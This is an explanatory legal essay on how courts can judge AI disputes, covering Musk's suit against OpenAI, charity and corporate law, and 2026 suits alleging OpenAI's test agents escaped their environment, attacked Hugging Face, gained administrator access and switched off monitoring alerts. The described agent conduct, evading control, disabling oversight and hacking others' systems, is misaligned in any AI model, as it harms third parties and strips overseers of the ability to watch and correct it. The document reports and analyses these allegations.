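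OpenAI also argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had lost any such right by giving through intermediary funds. The judge rejected both arguments. Until 1964 only California's attorney general could bring such a case, but the courts have since allowed trustees, and then donors, to sue. In one case, a foundation that had funded a heart surgery professorship at UCLA sued because the university hadn't appointed a qualified person to it.

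Musk's claim was strongest in its narrowest part, which concerned the terms of his gifts. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said he had attached two: OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. A judge can interpret both terms from letters, accounts and testimony, as in any dispute about a gift, without deciding what is good for humanity.

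Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion, payable to himself. OpenAI (2026) complained that he had dropped this demand for new remedies on "the eve of trial". Fortune (2026) reported that he now wanted Brockman removed as well as Altman, and an end to the for-profit structure. The case was now about money, control and corporate form.

### The jury and the danger of AI

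Safety had been part of the founders' plan, so Musk called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, as an expert witness. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of his four opinions in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Russell could tell the jury that AI is a transformative technology, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway.

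She excluded the fourth, that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without adopting them, and she held that their risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury outweighed their value as evidence. On 30 April 2026, three days into the trial, she told the lawyers that he couldn't discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios at all, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

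The ruling was reasonable for this case. Whether OpenAI broke a promise to stay a nonprofit doesn't depend on the odds of extinction, and jurors who had just heard those odds might have punished the company for them. But the ruling had a drawback, because the founders chose a nonprofit partly out of fear of what AI could do, and that fear was evidence of what they meant, whether or not it was justified.

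Russell, who testified on 4 May, was the only expert Musk called to speak directly about AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), and he offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. Even a verdict for Musk would therefore have given a later court almost no information about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

### What the verdict left open

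The jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Since he sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024, the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. The defendants pointed to a September 2020 post in which he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that the earlier deals hadn't troubled him and that the breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that he had brought both claims too late.

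Neither the jury nor the judge decided:

- whether Musk's $38 million created a charitable trust or was general support
- whether the terms of any trust included open source and nonprofit status
- whether the 2023 Microsoft deal, or anything else OpenAI did, broke those terms
- whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves
- whether Microsoft had helped them break a trust, a claim that fell with the main one
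- whether Musk's own efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should have counted against him, a defence mentioned in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*

Most of Musk's claims weren't part of this trial, and neither were OpenAI's claims against him. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge to let his appeal go ahead without waiting for the remaining claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she suggested the appeal would be an uphill battle, and she is probably right, since appeal judges rarely disturb findings of fact. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) expect the appeal judges to consider little beyond when a reasonable person would have noticed the change. Even if Musk won on that point, he would most likely get a new trial, not a ruling on OpenAI's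 mission.

### How charity law judges public benefit

Judges have been deciding for centuries whether a purpose benefits the public, because charities have to meet that test, so "benefit of humanity" may not be too vague for a court to apply. English courts have explained the limits most carefully.

In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v IRC* (1948), a group that wanted to ban experiments on live animals claimed the tax exemption for charities. An English judge had accepted such societies as charities in 1895 because they meant to do good, and he thought the court should stay neutral about whether they were right. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that approach by four votes to one. The society claimed that people would benefit morally by becoming less cruel. The tax commissioners had heard evidence that a ban would do far greater damage to medical research, and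 so to public health. Lord Simonds saw no difficulty weighing a material benefit against a moral one, and held that the court had to look at the overall effect, whatever the society believed.

The Lords' second reason was that the society's main aim was to change the law, and a court can't judge whether a change in the law would be good for the public. This reason was central in *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982), where Mr Justice Slade held that a trust Amnesty International had set up to work for the release of prisoners of conscience and an end to torture wasn't a charity. He reasoned that a judge in London would usually lack the evidence to predict what a new law would do in another country, and even with the evidence would be taking over the legislature's work. A ruling that a foreign government should change its laws might also damage Britain's relations with it.

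*Southwood v Attorney General* (2000) comes closest to the arguments about AI. The founders of a trust wanted to educate the public about disarmament, and their materials promoted the view that countries should demilitarise to secure peace. The Court of Appeal accepted that peace is better than war and that teaching people this benefits the public. But it could not decide whether disarmament or military strength was the better way to secure peace. It therefore could not find that promoting disarmament benefited the public, and it held that the trust was not a charity.

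A judge asked to enforce a mission to benefit humanity would often face the same difficulty. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be safe, but people disagree about whether the world is safer when anyone can download a powerful model or when a few companies keep the weights. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk in favour of "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and many people at AI companies now think the opposite. A court that declared either side right would be doing what the judges in *Southwood* refused to do.

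The vivisection case leaves judges some room to weigh benefit against harm where the evidence is strong and points one way. If tests showed that a model reliably helped amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer could name only small benefits, a judge could weigh those benefits against the danger. Evidence about a model that finds software flaws would rarely be so one-sided.

The question in these cases is also easier than the one in Musk's lawsuit. A judge granting charitable status decides only whether a purpose can benefit the public, not whether each later decision served that purpose well. American courts are also more accepting of campaigns to change the law, so a lawful group like Amnesty could probably be a charity in the United States.

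### How a judge can enforce a vague mission

Courts do sometimes enforce a charity's purposes strictly when the founders stated them concretely. The founding articles of Queen of Angels Hospital, a Los Angeles nonprofit, committed it to running a hospital. In 1971 its board leased the building to a company and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics might well have done more good, but in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court stopped the plan because a clinic isn't a hospital and the board couldn't abandon the corporation's purpose.

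*Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) was similar. Some trustees objected that the majority was turning a college of osteopathy into a conventional medical school. For the first time, the California Supreme Court let trustees sue, and it didn't have to decide which kind of medicine was better.

These cases show how Musk could have won if he had sued earlier. A judge can compare "remain a nonprofit", like "run a hospital", with what happened. "Open source when applicable" is weaker, since OpenAI can argue that publication stopped being applicable once models became dangerous or expensive. Only a plain betrayal, such as insiders taking the charity's assets for themselves, would violate "benefit humanity" alone. OpenAI responded to that charge that its nonprofit arm, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is worth about $200 billion. Musk's best evidence for the charge was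 Brockman's stake, worth about $30 billion.

A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes without being a donor, and can negotiate clearer terms before a dispute reaches court. California's and Delaware's attorneys general spent about a year examining OpenAI's restructuring, and in October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose it. The Foundation appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit board.

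A judge could enforce much of this. Minutes and emails would show whether the committee received the test results, or whether someone released a model that the committee had told the company to hold, but not whether the committee was right to allow a release. A rule about who sits on each board can't guarantee independence either. In May 2026, Local News Matters found that the two boards were identical except for one person.

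One of the conditions keeps a promise from OpenAI's 2018 charter. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This is unusually specific for a promise about the benefit of humanity, but it would still be very hard to enforce, because a judge would have to decide which rival shares those values and how close it is to building AGI.

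The attorneys general's decisions played almost no part in Musk's trial. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention that there had been negotiations but kept the outcome from the jury. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers couldn't have questioned the offices about their decisions, and California's agreement provided that it had no effect on other cases.

### Deference to directors

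Even a court that can interpret the mission will rarely overrule the people who run the company. Under the business judgment rule, American judges presume that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise. Courts apply much the same rule to nonprofits. They defer partly because judges aren't business experts and partly because a reasonable gamble looks foolish after it fails.

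The business judgment rule fits a decision to release a model well. If directors read the safety tests, heard the objections and chose to go ahead, a judge would almost certainly leave the decision alone, even if most outside experts thought it reckless. Directors lose this protection if they have a personal stake. In Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, they may then have to prove that the deal was fair. Musk's lawyers concentrated on the founders' wealth for this reason.

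Directors can also lose protection by paying no attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee, schedule or reporting system for food safety, the company's most important risk. The judges didn't need expertise in food production to rule on this. An AI company's board that never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests would be exposed to the same kind of claim, but a board that asked for them, read them and released the model anyway would be much less exposed.

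OpenAI's for-profit arm, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit, whereas directors of an ordinary company mainly serve shareholders. Delaware's statute makes this duty very hard to enforce, even when the stated benefit is to humanity. A balancing decision satisfies the law if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

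Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time of the verdict, that is about $17 billion worth. For a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough, so a listing would let far more shareholders sue. But investors have little reason to demand that a profitable model stay unreleased. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter than the statute because it excludes profit from safety decisions, and state officials can enforce it without owning shares.

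### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Musk had asked a judge to rule on AGI because the contract gave the decision to OpenAI's own board. His complaint argued that Altman and Microsoft had chosen a new board after the old one fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, and that the new board would never declare AGI while Microsoft stood to lose by it. It was just as reasonable to worry that OpenAI could have declared AGI early to escape its obligations.

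OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves much open to dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants and judges could apply that test much more easily, but it measures commercial success more than intelligence, so a very capable model that OpenAI gave away would never qualify.

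In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's rights to the models would run until 2032 either way. Courts usually accept the decision of an expert whom both sides have agreed to in a contract, unless there was fraud or an obvious mistake. A judge would then have had to decide only whether the panel had done the job it was given.

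In late April 2026, as Musk's trial was starting, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology has advanced. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Because the terms now depend on dates and a cap instead of AGI, the panel seems to have little or nothing left to decide, and a judge enforcing the contract would mostly have to check dates and payments.

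## Unreasonable risk, public nuisance and unfair business practice

Musk could rely on a gift and some emails, but most people who fear an AI model have neither. They turn instead to general rules, such as those that require reasonable care and forbid endangering a community or doing business unfairly. The rules are old and deliberately open-ended, so a court must decide what counts as unreasonable or unfair. The plaintiffs in the two San Francisco suits of November 2026 want judges to apply these rules to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

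### The nonprofits' case against five companies

The four nonprofits make a single claim, under the UCL, and ask for an injunction but no money. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)
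- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs start with past harm, citing reports that, after the July break-in, several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which models attacked other systems or otherwise acted outside human control. The four other incidents they describe at the start involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Their opening case against Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, consists of warnings. Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon", and Google DeepMind researchers wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity". A judge who found the hacking unlawful would need separate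 evidence before ordering Google or Meta to stop anything.

Some of the warnings are also old. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark is better evidence that he knew people feared AI than that the fear is justified.

The nonprofits argue that the companies don't understand their own systems and know of no reliable way to control them. They say each new model is more capable and therefore more dangerous, so the only adequate precaution is to stop. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the injunction as targeting further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A judge who barred new models would have to define "new", because companies update these products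 constantly and a security fix can involve retraining the model.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. None had filed an answer by 13 November. California gives defendants 30 days to answer after they receive a complaint, so no answer was due before mid-December.

### California's case against OpenAI

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of that month, he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he brings claims for public nuisance and under the UCL against the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company.

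The state gives this account. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells but deliberately omits or removes them when it experiments. It assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Investigators have since found similar attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

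Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds the state's allegation that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went further. Boone also reports an allegation that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

Removing safeguards for a test isn't careless in itself, because testers who want to know whether a model can break into a network have to stop it from refusing to try. Bonta argues more convincingly that OpenAI ran such models in a test environment with known flaws and didn't watch them closely enough. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because courts rarely hold people liable for harm they had no reason to expect.

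The state's most striking number is the more than 80 times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing. But a judge can't estimate a probability from it without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than eighty minor ones in ten million. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

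Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties, abatement (ending the nuisance) and the profits from the risky practices. He hasn't asked the court to stop OpenAI from building models. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), he compares the case to ones about cars and toys, whose makers can't build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. These are statements to the press, and OpenAI's formal answer wasn't due before mid-December either.

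### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Neither San Francisco suit pleads negligence, although both depend on the idea of unreasonable risk. The ten counts in Florida's suit do include negligence, along with gross negligence, strict liability (which requires no carelessness) and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

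The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that this depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of preventing it. The owner is negligent if

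B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison should use ΔP, the amount by which the precaution cuts the probability:

B < ΔP × L.

Suppose that delaying a model for further testing would cost $600 million and that the feared loss is $100 billion. The delay is justified if it cuts the probability of the loss by more than 0.6 percentage points. The company's expert estimates a cut of 0.1 points, which makes the delay worth $100 million. The plaintiff's expert estimates 3 points, which makes it worth $3 billion. The experts reach opposite conclusions even though they agree on the cost of the delay and the size of the loss.

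How the judge handles that disagreement can decide the case. Suppose she thinks the company's expert is 75 per cent likely to be right. If she adopts the more likely estimate, as a court would normally do with a disputed fact, the company wins. If she weights the two estimates by how likely each is to be right, the expected cut is about 0.8 points (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 3), and the delay is justified. With this weighting and these figures, a chance of just over 17 per cent that the plaintiff's expert is right would be enough to justify the delay.

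The second method is better for deciding what to do about a risk, but it rewards exaggeration. Each side chooses its own expert, and a plaintiff who finds one willing to say 30 points instead of 3 could succeed even if the judge thought that expert had less than a 2 per cent chance of being right. So the judge has to consider how the experts reached their numbers, and can't just average them.

The other two quantities are also hard to measure. The burden of a delay includes what users lose. For a model that finds software flaws, that includes the attacks defenders could have prevented with it. If rivals release similar models in the meantime, the delay may barely reduce the risk, or may even increase it. And if the feared loss is everyone's death, the formula stops being useful. American regulators value a statistical life at more than $10 million, so eight billion lives come to at least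 $80 quadrillion. Reducing the probability of that loss by less than one in 100 million would then justify the $600 million delay, and no expert can measure a probability that small.

Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that only the cost of care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. American juries usually aren't given a formula and instead decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. A judge can still use the formula to identify which fact the parties disagree about. In the example, both the dispute and the uncertainty concern the effect of the delay.

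### Public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything injurious to health, or that obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The nonprofits use this language when they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of computer systems. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and it is usually unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

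Nuisance balancing can favour a valuable business even when it causes obvious harm. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging neighbours' homes. The permanent damage came to $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if it paid the neighbours. AI companies will make the same comparison on a far larger scale, weighing the benefits to medical research, software and the wider economy against the harm from incidents so far. Damages are a much weaker remedy when the feared harm could bankrupt the company.

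Courts can also act before harm occurs, although Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were doubtful about using that power against AI. The most useful precedent is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state's permission. The village's experts predicted that the ground would sink and the chemicals would leak, but the company's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. Geologists later found chemicals moving through the ground much faster than the company had predicted, so the judge was right on a disputed technical forecast.

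One of the Illinois judges, Howard Ryan, added that the worse the potential harm, the less probable it needs to be. That rule would help the nonprofits. But the judge in Wilsonville was ruling on one site, where experts could measure the soil and mine tunnels, and the order closed only that site. A freeze on frontier AI would cover models that don't exist yet.

Bonta's claim looks more like the landfill case, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers and the danger spread from there to other people's property. The harder case is a product that a company sells lawfully and others misuse. California's courts have gone further than most in holding such sellers liable. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew of the danger. But the litigation lasted from 2000 to 2019, when the companies agreed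 to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court took the opposite view in an opioid case, overturning a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products, and that applying it there would let courts make policy for whole industries.

A developer that releases a dual-use model would therefore face very different odds of liability in Oklahoma and in California. Even in California, the paint companies lost because they promoted a use they knew was dangerous. A developer that promoted its model for repairing software, screened its users and warned about attacks would have a much better defence than one that advertised the model's ability to break into computer systems.

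### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The UCL prohibits three kinds of business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one. Judges decide these claims without a jury, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2020, so a single judge would have to understand and weigh the evidence about the models.

A business practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The most obvious one here is the law against hacking, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an earlier suit, from September, in which a public interest law nonprofit alleged that OpenAI had "straightforwardly violated California law". But California's computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission, and no OpenAI employee is known to have chosen to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiffs will have to argue that a company acts knowingly when it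 keeps running agents it knows to be escaping. Lawyers can argue about that using emails and logs, and the judge needs only a rough idea of how the agents work. The nonprofits can also argue that the practice is unlawful because it is a public nuisance. That may help them, because a private plaintiff who sues for public nuisance directly must show a special injury.

"Unfair" has no settled meaning, and California's appeal courts have used three tests for it in consumer cases. The first weighs the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice, much as in nuisance. The second requires the practice to violate a policy set out in a particular statute or regulation. The third asks whether the injury is substantial, whether the practice's benefits outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. The first test gives judges the most discretion. Under the second, the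 nonprofits could cite SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as evidence of a public policy against catastrophic risk, and the companies would reply that the law's policy is disclosure.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anybody relied on its assurances. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a claim proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, so the rule covers a company's description of how it operates as well as its advertisements. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld a total of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants.

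This is the part of California's case that a judge is best equipped to decide. OpenAI said it tested its models under constant oversight, and its logs and messages should show whether anyone was watching, so the judge doesn't need to know how dangerous the models were. General statements, such as "we take safety seriously", are usually too vague to be deceptive, so the outcome will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements.

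### Where a judge can find a standard

A company's own safety rules give a judge something definite to apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". A model with High ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development. A judge could ask which category OpenAI had assigned to the models it was testing in July, and whether the required safeguards were in place. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and California courts have long accepted a breach of internal safety rules as evidence of negligence.

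The drawback is that if judges punish companies for breaking their own strict rules, lawyers will recommend vague ones. SB 53 reduces that temptation, because since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish frameworks, follow them and justify any important change. Voluntary promises vary widely in usefulness. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said that OpenAI's concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". A judge could do little with that phrase, but could easily enforce the detailed terms about who may halt a release.

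Industry custom is another reference point, and Pusateri's reply that every major lab has the same problem is partly an appeal to it. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, limits the force of that reply. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 gale off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

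In *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing radios were cheap, and other tugs had shown that they worked. In his November suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI could have contained and monitored its agents better, so he needs to identify the precautions it failed to take. Other labs' methods would be good evidence of what was possible. The nonprofits claim in their November suit that no reliable method of control exists. If so, no lab neglected an available precaution, and the case doesn't help them. They have to show that a reasonable company would not build the models at all.

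Legislators have also said how large a catastrophe is. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
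- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face attack fits the descriptions of a cyberattack and of evading control, but nothing suggests that it came near the size threshold. That threshold sets only the size of the loss, and no number defines a "material" probability. A risk that meets the definition triggers duties to plan and disclose but does not bar release. In the illustrative example, a $1 billion loss would justify the $600 million delay only if the delay cut the probability of that loss by at least 60 percentage points.

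New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have given judges a standard written for release cases, by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments removed the ban and aligned the act with SB 53, including its threshold of 50 people. Similarly, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

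The companies can argue that both states considered a reasonableness rule for frontier models and rejected it. This argument has some force against a judge who wants to read such a rule into the word "unfair". It has less force against nuisance and negligence law, which existed long before these bills. California courts also give little weight to bills that never became law.

### Judges as regulators

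Companies object that suits like these turn judges into regulators. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued under federal nuisance law to limit power plants' carbon emissions. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources. They can't commission studies or invite public comment on a proposed rule, and see only the evidence the parties present.

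Separate lawsuits can also produce conflicting rules. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in complaints that the states had filed separately. According to Claims Journal, the states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. Specialists have no agreed test for that, so each judge could adopt a different one. An order would also bind only OpenAI, not its rivals. Pusateri made this point about Florida's suit when he asked for policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company".

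The usual reply is that courts have always applied reasonableness to new machines without waiting for a regulator. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and threw out its owner. New York's highest court held that Buick owed him a duty of care, even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and should have inspected the wheel. No federal agency regulated car safety for another fifty years. Judges have also set technical limits. After Georgia complained that fumes from two Tennessee copper smelters were killing its forests, the Supreme Court in 1915 limited one smelter's emissions to 20 tons of sulphur a day in the growing season and 40 tons at other times, and appointed a university scientist to inspect it.

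These precedents support Bonta much more than the nonprofits. The judges in the Buick and smelter cases could examine a broken wheel or dead trees, and a narrow order or a payment dealt with the problem. No judge had to decide whether Buick could design its next car. Similarly, a judge can consider whether OpenAI should have isolated a test environment or reacted to warnings.

The power plant ruling also depended on the fact that Congress had already put an agency in charge. Congress has done nothing comparable for frontier AI. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill is before Congress, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it passes, the companies will probably argue that it displaces the state-law claims in both San Francisco suits. Their success will depend on how clearly Congress says so, because the Supreme Court in 2011 left open whether the states could still sue under their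 own nuisance laws.

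## How judges learn technical facts and how often they get them right

The judge who decides the UCL claims in the San Francisco suits will almost certainly have no training in machine learning, so experts will have to explain how the models behave and how well the companies control them. Courts have several ways to get these explanations and rules for rejecting bad ones, and a few researchers have measured how well judges use both.

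### Experts hired by the parties

Nearly all technical evidence comes from experts whom the parties choose and pay. In a federal civil case, an expert's report must set out each opinion and the data behind it, and the other side may ask the judge to exclude the testimony. If the judge admits the testimony, the other side can cross-examine the expert at trial, and usually a rival expert disagrees.

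The test for excluding expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Until then, many federal courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923) and admitted a scientific method if specialists generally accepted it. *Admitting Doubt* (2010) describes the change as moving the decision from scientific communities to judges. The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested, has been reviewed by other scientists, and is accepted by specialists, as well as how often it gives wrong answers and what standards control its use. In 1999 the Court extended this screening to engineers and other technical experts, so it would cover someone who tests AI models for a living.

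Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The committee behind the amendment explained that many judges had wrongly left juries to decide whether testimony met them.

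The November suits are in state court, where California's own rules on expert testimony apply. In *Sargon v. USC* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. Judges also still ask whether specialists generally accept a new scientific technique.

Screening expert testimony has less effect in a release case than in an ordinary jury trial. A judge deciding without a jury has to study testimony before excluding it, so the judge has already seen whatever is excluded. Screening is also looser at the preliminary injunction stage, when federal judges often accept expert statements that they would examine much more strictly at trial.

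### Neutral help

A judge who doesn't trust the parties' experts, or can't follow them, can get help elsewhere.

| Source of help | Who chooses and pays | Can the parties question them? |
|---|---|---|
| Party expert | Each side chooses and pays its own | Yes, before and during trial |
| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706) | The judge chooses, often from the parties' suggestions; in most civil cases the parties pay in shares the judge sets | Yes, before and during trial |
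| Technical adviser | The judge chooses; the parties usually pay | Usually not |
| Special master (Rule 53) | The judge chooses after hearing the parties, who usually pay | They can object to the master's findings, and the judge normally decides those points afresh |
| Tutorial | Each side usually sends and pays its own presenters | The judge asks the questions, and the answers usually don't count as evidence |

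A technical adviser, like a law clerk with a science degree, explains the evidence to the judge in private without adding to it. Because the advice is private, the parties may never learn that the adviser got something wrong. A special master takes over part of the judge's own work, such as supervising discovery or calculating damages. In 1997 a federal judge in Washington appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a dispute over whether Microsoft could bundle its web browser with Windows. The appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because a judge can't hand over the central questions in a case just because they are complicated. A judge in a release case therefore couldn't ask a master to decide how dangerous the model is if the company objected.

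Tutorials are the cheapest way for judges to learn technical facts. In March 2018, Judge William Alsup held one on climate science in a public nuisance case that San Francisco and Oakland had brought against five oil companies. He sent the parties eight questions beforehand, including one about what caused the ice ages. Chevron's lawyer accepted the mainstream science. Alsup accepted it too, but he dismissed the case because he thought the other branches of government should deal with global warming. An appeal court later set that ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds.

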